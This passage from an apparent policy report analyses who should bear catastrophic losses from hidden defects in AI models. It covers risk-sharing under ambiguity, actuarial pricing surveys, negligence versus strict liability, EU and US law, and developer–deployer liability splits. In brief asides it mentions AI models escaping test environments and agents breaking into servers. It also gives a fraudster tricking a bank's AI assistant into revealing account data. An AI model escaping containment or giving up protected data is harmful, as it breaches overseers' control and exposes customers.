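Borch's rule from the last section, which divides a common loss in proportion to risk tolerance, assumes that everyone agrees on the probability. The rule still works if everyone is equally unsure. *Optimal Risk-Sharing Rules and Equilibria with Choquet-Expected-Utility* (Chateauneuf, Dana and Tallon, 2000) proves that when ambiguity-averse parties have the same beliefs, the efficient divisions are the same as for people who share a single ordinary probability. The result covers a class of preferences that includes many cases of maxmin.

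If the shareholders, insurers and taxpayers in the last section all follow maxmin with the same range of probabilities, each plans for a 1 in 100 chance of the defect, because each is worse off when it occurs. They should still bear $12 billion, $6 billion and $42 billion respectively. Ambiguity raises the amount they would pay to avoid the loss but does not change how they should share it.

Different beliefs change the shares drastically. If each group has exponential utility and a single probability of its own, repeating the derivation of Borch's rule gives

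loss borne by i = (tᵢ/T) × L + tᵢ × (average log odds − i's log odds)

Here tᵢ is the group's risk tolerance, T is the total tolerance and L is the loss. The log odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), and the average weights each group by its tolerance. A group that thinks the loss is unlikely has low log odds, so it takes on more of the loss.

| Beliefs | Shareholders | Insurers | Taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|
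| Everyone believes 1 in 100 | Lose $12 billion | Lose $6 billion | Lose $42 billion |
| Everyone follows maxmin with the full range | Lose $12 billion | Lose $6 billion | Lose $42 billion |
| Shareholders believe 1 in 10,000, the others 1 in 100 | Lose $234 billion | Gain $22 billion | Gain $152 billion |
| Shareholders believe 1 in 10,000, the others follow maxmin with the full range | Lose $60 billion | No change | No change |

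In the third row, the shareholders are so confident that they bet an extra $174 billion against the defect, which they could never pay. In the last row, ambiguity aversion stops the betting. Insurers and taxpayers assume the probability is 1 in 100 when a contract would cost them money in the loss year and 1 in 10,000 when it would pay them, so they take neither side. This agrees with Chateauneuf and his co-authors, who show that if there are only two possible states and the parties' beliefs overlap, an efficient division never makes any party richer in the state where total wealth is lower. They also show that this can fail with three or more states.

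The last row leaves the whole loss with the developer's shareholders, in line with the argument from Knight, but only because they think the loss less likely than everyone else does. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) proposes a test that excludes gains that depend on such differences in belief. A trade counts as an improvement only if at least one shared belief would make it attractive to everyone involved. Moving from the first row to the last fails this test because Borch's division is already efficient under any belief the parties could share. A government choosing who pays should therefore not treat a developer's willingness to keep the risk as evidence that the developer should bear it.

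Two parties may fail to trade even if they are unsure in exactly the same way. *Uncertainty and Risk in Financial Markets* (Rigotti and Shannon, 2005) models people who leave their current position only for one that is better under every probability they consider. In this model, some assets may go untraded, and many different prices can be consistent with equilibrium. In the worked case, such a buyer would pay only about $6 million to $10 million for full cover, because a higher premium looks like a bad deal if the chance of loss is 1 in 10,000. A maxmin buyer with the same range of probabilities would pay $600 million. Predicting whether shared ignorance will prevent trade therefore requires knowing which rule buyers follow.

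Contracts are much simpler if they depend only on the size of the total loss. Strzalecki and Werner (2011), in *Efficient Allocations under Ambiguity*, ask when such contracts are efficient. Suppose either a payments defect or a coding defect could cause a $60 billion loss. If the insurer thinks the payments defect is the more likely cause and the developer thinks the coding defect is, both would prefer a contract in which each pays more of the loss when it comes from the cause they consider less likely. If they agree on the relative odds of the two causes, the contract can depend only on the size of the loss, even if they disagree about how likely a $60 billion loss is. Strzalecki and Werner extend this familiar result to ambiguity-averse parties by defining what it means for them to agree about the causes of a given loss.

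The parties may also differ in how much they dislike ambiguity. Other things equal, those who dislike it least should bear more of an ambiguous loss. This weakens the case for placing such losses with insurers, because Hogarth and Kunreuther (1989), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Insurance*, found that people were more averse to ambiguity when pricing policies in the role of firms than in the role of consumers.

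### What actuaries and underwriters charge

Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992), in *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, tested how professionals price risks under each combination of known or unknown probabilities and independent or common losses. They wrote to 1,165 members of the Casualty Actuarial Society in North America, and 469 replied. The actuaries advised an invented computer maker on the price of a one-year warranty for a component that costs $100 to repair.

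The researchers varied four things, which produced 24 versions of the question:

- The company expected to sell 10,000 or 100,000 computers.
- The chance of a breakdown was 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 or 1 in 10.
- Experts agreed on that chance, or they disagreed so much that the actuary should have no confidence in it.
- Breakdowns were random, or a manufacturing flaw meant that if the component failed in one computer it would fail in all of them.

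The actuaries who faced disagreement were given a best estimate equal to the known probability given to the others, so any difference in price came from a lack of confidence in that estimate. *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) reports the median answers for 100,000 computers as dollars of cover per dollar of premium. The table converts them into the price of one warranty.

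| Chance of breakdown | Expected cost | Known, independent | Unknown, independent | Known, all fail together | Unknown, all fail together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $0.10 | $0.11 | $0.50 | $0.10 | $1.00 |
| 1 in 100 | $1.00 | $1.05 | $2.00 | $1.22 | $11.11 |
| 1 in 10 | $10.00 | $10.00 | $12.50 | $12.50 | $25.00 |

The actuaries charged most when the probability was unknown and all the computers would fail together, and their markup was largest for the rarer breakdowns. Five of the six actuaries who refused to insure at all faced these conditions. Another actuary, given a best estimate of 1 in 10, said he would either refuse or charge close to the full cost of the repair. An insurer faces the same conditions when a popular AI model has a hidden defect.

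Each median comes from only 14 to 22 actuaries, and individual answers varied widely. In the condition where the median is $11.11, the mean of the 1992 paper's price measure implies a price of about $5. The finding that ambiguity raises prices is much better supported than any single price, because it held in every pair of conditions.

Ordinary expected utility can explain part of this pattern. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a loss at 10% and another at 30%, and the insurer trusts them equally. For two independent policies, it expects 0.4 losses, the same as if the chance were known to be 20%. But the variance rises from 0.32 to 0.34, because whichever expert is right about one policy is right about both. Not knowing the shared probability makes otherwise independent losses correlated, so a risk-averse insurer should charge more. If the policies all have losses together or not at all,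 however, the insurer faces a single gamble with an average chance of 20%. Under expected utility, the experts' disagreement shouldn't affect the price in that case, but the actuaries still raised their prices.

Some of them wrote notes on their questionnaires that suggest how. Most of those who explained their reasoning started with the expected cost, and many then added a margin. One multiplied by 1.25, which they labelled a "conf factor", presumably for confidence.

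Surveys of underwriters and reinsurers found the same tendency. Kunreuther and colleagues wrote to 190 insurance companies and received 171 questionnaires from 43 of them. For a 1 in 100 chance that an underground storage tank would leak and cause $1 million of damage, underwriters charged $17,500 on average when both the probability and the loss were well specified. They charged $27,000 when experts disagreed about the probability, and $32,300 when the size of the loss was uncertain too. The expected loss was $10,000 in each case.

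Reinsurers priced cover for a defective product with a 1 in 200 chance of causing a loss. Their average answers imply a price of about $8,500 per $1 million of cover when the probability was known and $14,300 when it was ambiguous. Only 9% of the reinsurers surveyed responded, so this is the weakest of the three surveys. A later experiment, *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better Than Conflicting Expertise?*, also found that American insurers charged more to cover floods, hurricanes and house fires when the probability was ambiguous.

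Insurers can have rational reasons to charge more when the probability of a loss is unclear. One is the winner's curse, which Hogarth and Kunreuther discuss. When insurers' estimates differ, the one with the lowest estimate offers the lowest premium and wins the customers, but its estimate is also the most likely to be too low. A sensible insurer therefore adds a margin to protect itself. Another reason is that managers have more to lose from an insolvency than diversified shareholders do. Kunreuther and colleagues warn that margins may also accumulate, because an underwriter may add one without realising that the actuary already has.

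All of these prices come from questionnaires, where respondents lost no business by quoting too much. Hogarth and Kunreuther expect ambiguity to matter less in markets where professionals make the same decision repeatedly and learn quickly from the results. An insurer covering AI losses that hit many policyholders at once would get no such practice. As a rough illustration, a best estimate of 1 in 1,000 in the worked case gives an expected loss of $60 million a year, and a tenfold markup like the one in the table's first row would make the premium $600 million. That happens to equal the maxmin premium, but the markup comes from a question about $100 repairs, which is weak evidence of how insurers would price a $60 billion policy.

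### Losses nobody has imagined

In all the models above, the parties can at least list what might happen. Unawareness means that an event is missing from the list. Knight briefly mentioned occurrences so unexpected that one could hardly call the failure to foresee them an error of judgement. One party may be unaware of an event that another has already considered. AI researchers had discussed models escaping their test environments long before the Hugging Face breach, but an underwriter pricing a hosting company's cyber policy might never have thought of it.

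Widening the range of probabilities doesn't help with unawareness, because a maxmin insurer still takes its worst case from the events it has listed. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, proved that the usual way of modelling knowledge cannot represent any nontrivial form of unawareness. Arrow's contracts have the same limitation, since nobody can specify a payout for a state nobody has described.

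Interviews suggest that reinsurers treat the two problems differently. They told Kunreuther and colleagues that they would probably still write a policy when experts disagreed about the probability, though perhaps at a higher price. But when they suspected they were missing information that could matter, they tended to decline at any price. The researchers connect these refusals with adverse selection, the danger that the customers who most want cover know something the insurer doesn't.

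The tools that still apply depend on the size of a loss, not on its cause. A policy limit caps what an insurer pays, and nobody has to estimate a probability to set one. The parties can also agree to divide any loss above a certain size in proportion to their risk tolerance, whatever causes it. This gives up the gains from tailoring shares to particular causes, but nobody can tailor a contract to a cause they haven't thought of. The agreement must still define loss, and an unforeseen event may do a kind of harm that the definition leaves out.

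Once an event has happened or someone has thought of it, people can add it to the list of possibilities. In *"Reverse Bayesianism"*, Karni and Vierø (2013) propose that a person who discovers a new possibility should reduce the probabilities of the old ones proportionally, so that their relative odds stay the same. Under this rule, an insurer that thought a payments defect twice as likely as a coding defect would still think so after learning that agents can break into other companies' servers. But the rule doesn't determine how likely the break-ins are. The loss has gone from unimagined to ambiguous, so the insurer can at least price it with a margin or exclude it by name.

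## Whether developers and deployers should pay for harm nobody could foresee

A developer's tests will miss a defect that nobody thought of before release. If the defect costs other people money, the law has to settle whether the developer or its deployers owe them anything. A company that took reasonable care is not liable under a negligence rule, but it can be under strict liability. The choice of rule affects who bears the loss, how carefully developers work and how much AI they release.

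### Reasonable care when nobody knows the odds

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from the American judge Learned Hand. As Weil describes it in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, a defendant is careless if it failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented.

The precaution in the earlier example costs $100 million a year and halves the chance of the $60 billion loss. If that chance is 1 in 100, the precaution prevents $300 million of expected harm a year, so leaving it out is careless. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, it prevents only $3 million, and a reasonable company could skip it. The precaution prevents more expected harm than it costs only if the chance is above 1 in 300. That threshold is well inside the range of estimates in the worked case, so whether a company that skipped the precaution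 was careless depends on which estimate the court prefers.

Victims would also have to prove that the missing precaution caused their loss. American civil courts generally require them to show that it more likely than not did. If a precaution would have halved the chance of a loss, there is only a 50% chance that it would have prevented any given loss, which is just short of that standard. The victims would therefore need evidence about the particular defect, for example that the skipped tests included the kind of payment instruction that the model misread.

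If no reasonable precaution would have prevented the loss, the victims bear the full $60 billion under a negligence rule. The developer and the deployers owe no damages, so their liability insurers pay none. Under strict liability, the victims could collect up to $20.3 billion from the developer, and more if the rule covered deployers too.

### How much AI, as well as how carefully

Courts judge how a company does something, but rarely how much it does. Justia's *Liability Rules in Principle* gives the example of cyclists. A negligence standard may require them to wear helmets and obey traffic rules, but it does not address how often they ride. Similarly, a developer that tests every model properly owes nothing under negligence, whether it releases one model a year or ten.

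Shavell, in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, compared the two rules assuming that nobody minds risk for its own sake. In his analysis, strict liability has the advantage of influencing how much injurers do as well as how carefully they do it, because they also pay for the accidents that reasonable care fails to prevent. Weil similarly argues that even if courts applied Hand's formula perfectly, companies could still impose reasonable risks on other people for free, so they would engage in too much risky activity.

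Suppose the developer in the worked case has paid for the precaution, which leaves a 1 in 200 chance of the loss each year and an expected loss to victims of $300 million a year. If the model earns $250 million a year after all other costs, and has no other benefits, society would be better off without it. Under negligence, the developer would release the model anyway, because a careful developer owes nothing. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to pay $300 million a year and would hold the model back, provided it had the money to pay in full.

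This argument is weaker when the victims are the company's own customers. Customers who know about a danger will pay less for the product, so the company bears part of the cost even if it never owes damages.

### When one company faces every claim

Shavell's comparison leaves out the cost of bearing risk, which matters a great deal when a single defect causes every loss. *The design of liability rules for highly risky activities* (Nell and Richter, 2001) assumes that both sides are risk-averse and that insurance markets are imperfect. Very risky activities usually affect many people, so strict liability concentrates in one company a loss that negligence would leave spread among the victims. Nell and Richter therefore favour negligence when the victims deal with the injurer through a market. They reach no clear result when the victims are strangers, presumably because negligence spreads the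 loss but also allows excessive activity. They also argue that strict liability can work better with a cap on damages or an exclusion for unforeseeable losses.

Franzoni (2016), in *Correlated Accidents*, worked out how much the correlation between harms matters. In his model one injurer can harm n people, and r is the average correlation between their losses. Under negligence a careful injurer pays nothing and each victim bears only their own loss, so the correlation makes no difference. Under strict liability the injurer bears the total, whose variance is n[1 + (n − 1)r] times that of one victim's loss. It follows that, for the same level of care, strict liability has the lower cost of risk only if

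injurer's risk aversion × [1 + (n − 1)r] < victims' average risk aversion

If the harms are unrelated, r is 0, and strict liability does better whenever the injurer is less risk-averse than the victims. If one defect causes all the harms, r is 1 and the bracket equals n. Strict liability then does better only if the injurer's risk tolerance (one divided by risk aversion) is greater than the victims' combined tolerance.

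Franzoni concludes that negligence is better when harms are positively correlated and there are many potential victims, but the number may have to be very large. With the invented tolerances used earlier, $60 billion for the developer's shareholders and $1,400 for each victim, negligence has the lower cost of risk only with more than about 43 million victims. His formula is also an approximation for small losses, so it understates the burden on a million people who lose $60,000 each.

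Franzoni (2015) added ambiguity in *Liability law and uncertainty spreading*, using the smooth model from the last section. Each party's cost of uncertainty then has one part for not knowing whether the harm will happen and another that grows with the spread of the probabilities the party thinks possible. He found that strict liability is better for uncorrelated harms if the victims are at least as averse to uncertainty as the injurer, and that negligence is again better for correlated harms with many victims.

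In this model, victims' dislike of ambiguity justifies a stricter standard of care only if more care also narrows the range of probabilities. Longer testing before release would usually do that, because it produces evidence as well as fixing faults.

### When the developer misjudges the danger

Franzoni treats ambiguity aversion as a reasonable response to poor evidence, so he counts people's discomfort as a real loss. He contrasts this with a 2007 model by the legal scholar Joshua Teitelbaum, in which the response to ambiguity is more like a bias. An injurer who lacks confidence in the odds gives extra weight to the best outcome if he is an optimist, or to the worst if he is a pessimist. More ambiguity generally makes the optimist less careful and the pessimist more careful. Neither strict liability nor negligence is generally efficient in this model, but Teitelbaum suggested that ambiguity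 may affect negligence less.

For example, suppose the chance of the $60 billion loss is 1 in 100, but the developer believes it is 1 in 400 and could pay for the loss in full. Under strict liability, the developer declines the $100 million precaution because it seems to save only $75 million a year. Under negligence, the developer takes the precaution because doing so removes its liability altogether, which seems to save $150 million a year. A developer that put the chance below 1 in 600 would refuse under either rule.

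That advantage depends on the court knowing which precaution to require. If nobody had thought of the hazard, the court could not have set a standard for the developer to meet in guarding against it.

Chakravarty and Kelsey extended Teitelbaum's approach to cover accidents that victims can also guard against, and focused on care that makes harm smaller rather than less likely. Victims can also be too optimistic, so a rule that shifts the loss from an overconfident developer may shift it to overconfident victims. This matters more for deployers' customers, who can check their payments, than for people who don't know that an AI agent is handling their money.

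*The Negligence Rule Specificity under Radical Uncertainty* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Teitelbaum's. In its model, the injurer and victim have different beliefs about both the probability and the size of the damage, and only strict liability leads the injurer to take the best level of care. Strict liability has this effect only if the injurer has enough wealth to cover the damage, and in the case the paper works through, the injurer doesn't.

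These models reach different conclusions partly because they address different problems. Nell and Richter, like Franzoni, are mainly concerned with who can bear the loss at the lowest cost. The models of mistaken or conflicting beliefs are more concerned with care, where the main question is whose estimate of the risk should guide it. *Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree* points out that the developer's own estimate guides care under strict liability. Under negligence, the court's estimate has much more influence. A developer usually knows its AI model far better than a judge does, but it also has commercial reasons to believe the model is safe.

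Franzoni states that his 2015 paper does not address scientifically unknowable risks. The best argument for strict liability for those risks is that some precautions work even when nobody has identified the hazard. A developer can release a model in stages, watch for unusual behaviour and keep the ability to switch it off quickly. It has more reason to do so, and to look for undiscovered hazards, if it will pay for whatever goes wrong. If these measures work, the benefit probably outweighs the loss from dividing the risk imperfectly, as it did in the earlier three-party example.

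### The European defence for undiscoverable defects

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, without proof of fault. Under the development-risk defence in Article 11, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

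The defence depends on whether anyone could have found the defect, whereas negligence depends on whether searching for it would have been worth the cost.

| What it would have taken to find the defect | Negligence | Strict liability with the defence | Strict liability without the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test worth its cost | Developer pays | Developer pays | Developer pays |
| A known test that cost far more than the harm it could prevent | Victims bear the loss | Developer pays | Developer pays |
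| A test that nobody yet knew how to do | Victims bear the loss | Victims bear the loss | Developer pays |

In practice the middle row may be less favourable to victims. Franzoni, writing in 2015 about earlier rules, observed that the EU, the United States and Japan all judged design defects by what amounts to a negligence standard. Under the new directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect or the law requires. A court might decide that nobody is entitled to expect protection from a danger that would have cost too much to find.

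The defence depends on the state of knowledge when the product went on the market and during any later period in which the manufacturer controlled it. Under the directive, a manufacturer that can still supply software updates has control. If researchers published a test in March that exposed the defect, and the loss occurred in June, a developer still able to update its model would struggle to use the defence. A developer also cannot rely on its own ignorance, because the standard is whether science could have discovered the defect. But frontier developers do much of the research on how their models fail, so a developer might strengthen its defence by doing less of it.

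Technical complexity could help either the claimant or the developer. A court must presume a defect, or its causal link to the damage, if complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The developer can then argue as a defence that the same complexity made the defect undiscoverable. Mondaq's *Navigating the Evolving Product Liability Landscape* says it is an open question how the presumption and this defence will interact.

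Article 18 lets countries remove the defence. They can keep existing laws that do so if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. They can also introduce new ones, but these must be limited to specific categories of product, serve the public interest and be proportionate to that aim. A government could therefore try to remove the defence for frontier AI models alone, though it would have to justify this to the Commission and might have to wait six months.

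By June 2026 few governments had moved to use the option, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026):

- Finland had confirmed that it would leave the defence out, as under its previous law.
- Hungary had adopted the defence with a limit on its use for pharmaceuticals.
- Germany's draft kept the defence except for genetically engineered products.
- The Czech, Danish, Dutch and Swedish drafts kept the defence.
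- Thirteen countries, including France, Spain and Poland, had made no significant public progress on the directive.

None of the listed exceptions is specific to AI, though Finland's position would cover AI along with everything else.

The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected in May of that year. The old directive still governs earlier products. The worked case would probably fall outside the new rules with or without the defence, because they compensate only individuals, and only for death, injury, property damage and lost or corrupted data. They also exclude property and data used professionally. Money that an AI agent sends to the wrong account doesn't fit the covered harms well, although national law may provide another claim.

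The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. Tran cites both that proposal and the directive that passed as evidence that lawmakers recognise how hard it is for victims of AI to prove a claim.

### Whether frontier AI is abnormally dangerous

American law already imposes strict liability for activities that courts consider abnormally dangerous, such as blasting. According to Shavell (2018), such an activity must be uncommon and must create a highly significant danger even when the injurer takes reasonable care.

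There is a reasonable case that training and releasing frontier models meets both conditions for an abnormally dangerous activity. Only a handful of companies do it, and nobody knows how to test such models for every serious fault. But thousands of businesses use the finished models, and a court that treated use as the relevant activity would probably call it common. Whether the remaining danger is highly significant depends on the probability of harm, which nobody knows. A 1 in 100 annual chance of a $60 billion loss is much easier to call highly significant than a 1 in 10,000 chance.

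Shavell argues that limiting strict liability to uncommon activities is a logical error with perverse consequences, because strict liability would also be desirable for some common dangerous activities. Under this limit, an AI developer would find it easier to argue that its activity was ordinary as more businesses adopted its model, even though a single defect could then do more harm.

The main argument for using the doctrine is that a developer that pays only for carelessness has no financial reason to delay a model whose danger outweighs its benefits even with due care. Franzoni's work provides an argument against using it. He finds that strict liability shares risk better when an accident is likely or harms few people, and that negligence does so when an accident is unlikely or harms many. The second case fairly describes the worst losses people fear from AI. He notes that courts also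 call an activity abnormally dangerous because the possible harm is great, whereas his reasoning supports strict liability only when accidents are probable.

The doctrine is narrower than the debate might suggest. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, requires a foreseeable risk of physical harm, and the worked case involves only financial harm. Whether the risk was foreseeable is more debatable, because a court could find that people foresaw danger from frontier models in general even though nobody foresaw this defect. If the court required foresight of the particular defect, strict liability would leave victims uncompensated in the same cases that negligence does.

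Product liability would not easily fill that gap. American courts apply strict liability to manufacturing defects, such as a mouse in one bottle of a soft drink. For design defects, they normally excuse the producer if no safer design was available at reasonable cost. A fault in a model that every deployer runs looks much more like a design defect than a manufacturing defect.

### The Illinois bill and the case for limits

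Some legislators have proposed protecting developers more than negligence law does. Illinois Senate Bill 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would shield the developer of a frontier model from liability for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before release and publish a transparency report. The protocol must describe the developer's tests, risk thresholds and safeguards, but the bill sets no minimum level of safety.

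A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage to property rights. It must also result either from someone making or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon with the model's help, or from the model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a human did it.

These definitions would produce strange results. A careless developer whose model caused $900 million of damage by hacking could owe all of it, but would owe nothing if the damage were $60 billion. The shield might not even cover the defect in the worked case, because a person who misreads a payment instruction has usually committed no crime. The developer would then be better protected if its agents broke into bank accounts than if they misread an instruction.

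OpenAI supported the bill. A spokesperson said the bill focused on serious harm from the most advanced systems while still letting people and businesses have the technology, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). Another OpenAI representative warned of inconsistent state rules. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* reported that critics considered the bill unusually permissive.

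The innovation argument has a basis in economics, because developers capture only part of the benefit of what they build. In the earlier example, a model earned $250 million a year and caused $300 million of expected harm. If users also gained $200 million beyond what they paid, society would be better off with the model, but a developer facing strict liability for the full loss would not release it.

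This is a much better argument against strict liability than for SB 3444. A developer that takes reasonable care already owes nothing under negligence, so the shield would mainly benefit careless ones. Nell and Richter's case for limits doesn't support the bill either, because they meant the limits to supplement strict liability. Careful developers could still benefit if they feared that a court would mistake bad luck for carelessness after a huge loss, or if they wanted to avoid long lawsuits. Those are real problems, but the bill would address them by removing the incentive to take reasonable care against the largest harms.

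SB 3444 has not become law. The Illinois Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026, the bill's last recorded action (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026; BillTrack50, 2026). Illinois did enact a different law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July (WTTW, *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks*, 2026). It requires independent audits and reports of critical safety incidents, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it. People harmed by AI must still sue under existing law, such as negligence or product liability (Legal Examiner, *Illinois New AI Law Starts January 2027*).

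### How California's shield disappeared

The March 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let private organisations certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, certification would have given its developers and deployers a complete defence against all claims except those of intentional misconduct. The final version of the bill did not include this defence.

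The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) sets out the deterrence argument against protecting certified developers and deployers from lawsuits. Once a developer had its certificate, it would have little economic reason to keep looking for new risks. A deployer might avoid examining a certified product so that nobody could later show it had known of a danger. Certifiers competing for business would be tempted to lower their standards. In the analysis's example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but deploys it anyway, and it kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not sue the company or the developer.

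Supporters, including a group of academics and civil society experts, replied that independent experts could update safety standards faster than government agencies, and that legal clarity would encourage people to adopt AI. The Consumer Attorneys of California answered that a company can already cite compliance with good standards as evidence of reasonable care. They saw no reason why victims should lose their claims if the standards were poor.

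The bill's author first agreed to replace the complete defence with a presumption that the developer of a certified product had taken due care, which victims could rebut with evidence. Later versions dropped the presumption too, as the successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version on 9 September 2026. That version, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), directs a state agency to set criteria for independent verification organisations by 1 January 2028, but doesn't require any developer or deployer to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

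That is close to what the Consumer Attorneys said courts could already do. It also keeps most of the deterrent effect, because a developer with a clean audit can still lose if victims prove that it ignored a danger. But auditors can check only for hazards that someone has thought of. If nobody foresaw the defect, a clean audit is good evidence that the developer took reasonable care but poor evidence that its model was safe. Under negligence, only the developer's care matters, so the audit could help leave the victims to bear the $60 billion.

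## How liability is divided between developers and deployers

Most losses from commercial AI involve at least two companies, because a developer trains the model and a deployer uses it. In the worked case, victims could try to sue any of 4,001 companies. A court has to decide which companies owe money and how much, whether it applies negligence or strict liability.

### Tests for choosing who pays

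The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that a loss should fall on the cheapest cost avoider, the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Liability does little to prevent losses when it falls on a party that can do very little about them.

Posner and Rosenfield's *Impossibility and Related Doctrines in Contract Law* (1977) considers contracts that an unexpected event makes impossible or ruinously expensive to carry out. It proposes that the loss should fall on the superior risk bearer, the party that can prevent the event or insure against it more cheaply. Both require information, because a company that is unaware of a danger will neither prevent it nor set money aside for it.

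*In Defense of the Impossibility Defense* (Wagner, 1995) describes how an appeals court in 1987 excused the manufacturer Westinghouse from its promise to take away a nuclear plant's used fuel. Westinghouse had expected to make $20 million by reprocessing the fuel, but a change in federal policy ruled that out and left Westinghouse with an $80 million storage bill. Wagner also quotes the legal scholar Andrew Kull, who objected that no default rules set by judges "can usefully allocate unidentified risks".

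Companies don't seem to find the superior-bearer test useful either. Benoliel (2020), in *The Impossibility Doctrine in Commercial Contracts*, examined 1,926 contracts that companies had disclosed to the American securities regulator and found that most did not adopt it. Bayern (2019), in *The Impossibility of Simple Models of Impossibility in Contract Law*, adds that most kept the traditional rule and that none of the others explicitly used the test. Silence in a contract is weak evidence, because lawyers often copy standard forms. Still, Benoliel plausibly explains the pattern by noting that the test is expensive to apply and its results are uncertain. Those problems are a reason for a law to specify in advance who pays, even if it sometimes names the wrong party.

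Kull's objection applies more to insuring against an unidentified risk than to preventing it, because precautions such as releasing a model in stages also protect against unknown hazards.

### A defect, a faulty integration and a malicious user

The tests give different answers for different failures.

| Failure | Who can prevent it most cheaply | Who can bear it most cheaply | Who knows most about it |
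|---|---|---|---|
| A defect in the model | Developer | Developer's shareholders, up to the value of the company | Developer |
| A deployer connects the model badly | Deployer | Deployer, with insurance | Deployer |
| An end user misuses the model | The user, then whichever company could have blocked the misuse | Usually one of the companies | Depends on the misuse |

In the earlier example, the developer's $100 million precaution costs $25,000 for each of the 4,000 deployers. If every deployer had to run the same tests itself, the total cost would be $400 billion. The developer also has most of the information. *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a model bill from the campaign group Future of Life Institute, includes a finding that developers have "functionally exclusive access" to design choices, training data and test results. That finding is slightly overstated, since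 outside researchers also find faults, but few deployers could examine a frontier model as thoroughly as its developer can.

If a deployer integrates a model badly, for example by letting an agent pay out any amount and skipping a check that the developer recommended, the deployer made the mistake and could easily have avoided it. Losses from faulty integrations are mostly independent of one another, so an insurer can pool them.

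Liability for misuse is harder to assign. Suppose a fraudster persuades a bank's AI assistant to reveal other customers' account details. The fraudster could have prevented the loss by behaving honestly, but may be impossible to find or have no money. The next-best party to prevent it is probably the developer if the same trick works on every product that uses the model, or the bank if the trick works only because the bank gave the assistant access to every account.

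Even when a fault in the model causes the harm, a deployer can often reduce the damage. Suppose each deployer in the worked case could halve the harm by spending $10,000 a year to limit automated payments. Together, the deployers would spend $40 million a year and, at the high estimate of the probability, prevent $300 million of expected harm. The developer's precaution costs $100 million and would also prevent $300 million. Either precaution would still prevent $150 million if the other were already in place, so both are worthwhile. A rule that places liability only on the cheapest avoider could therefore lose a useful precaution.

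### How courts can split the bill

When several companies are liable, the law can divide the debt in different ways:

- **Several liability** makes each company pay only its own share, usually based on its part in causing the harm.
- **Joint and several liability** lets victims collect the whole amount from any liable company.
- **Contribution** lets a company that paid more than its share recover the excess from the others.
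- **Channelling** makes one party liable and protects everyone else from claims.

The table shows the outcome of the worked case under each division of liability if every insurer paid to its policy limit. For several liability, the assumed court allocation is 70% of the harm to the developer and 30% to the deployers.

| Who is liable | Developer and its insurer pay | Deployers and their insurers pay | Victims left unpaid |
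|---|---|---|---|
| Deployers alone | $0 | $24 billion | $36 billion |
| Developer alone | $20.3 billion | $0 | $39.7 billion |
| Both, severally | $20.3 billion | $18 billion | $21.7 billion |
| Both, jointly and severally | $20.3 billion | $24 billion | $15.7 billion |

Joint liability raises $6 billion more than several liability because the deployers have to cover some of the developer's share. They could claim this back through contribution, but the developer would have nothing left to pay them.

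Channelling all liability to the developer leaves victims with the least compensation, but 4,000 businesses survive, including many that did nothing wrong, and victims have only one company to sue. It could also free up the $4 billion of cover that insurers currently have at stake in the deployers' policies. If insurers could safely drop that cover and offer the same amount to the developer, victims would receive $24.3 billion, slightly more than they could collect from the deployers alone. However, there is no guarantee that insurers would offer it.

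### When the manufacturer should pay only the shortfall

Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, asked who should pay when a customer harms a stranger with a dangerous product. They found that customers alone should be liable if they can afford the damages. Customers will then use the product carefully and pay extra for a safer one, so manufacturers have a reason to supply it. If customers can't afford the damages, they prefer a cheaper and more dangerous product, because strangers bear part of the harm.

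In that case, Hay and Spier's solution is for customers to pay what they can and the manufacturer to pay the rest. If the harm is d and the customer's wealth is w,

customer pays min(d, w)

manufacturer pays d − min(d, w)

The manufacturer and customer then pay for the full harm between them, which gives the manufacturer the right incentive to make the product safe. Customers still take too little care, but more than they would if the manufacturer paid for everything.

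In the worked case, counting insurance, each deployer would pay $6 million and the developer would owe $9 million per deployer, or $36 billion in total. The developer has only $20.3 billion, so victims would receive $44.3 billion, the same as under joint and several liability. But if the defect caused only $6 million of harm through each deployer, the developer would pay nothing, because the deployers could just cover the entire $24 billion.

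That would be fine in Hay and Spier's model, which assumes that customers can see exactly how safe a product is before buying it. A deployer cannot see a hidden defect in an AI model, so it won't pay extra for a model without one. A developer could therefore have little financial reason to prevent defects that cost up to $24 billion.

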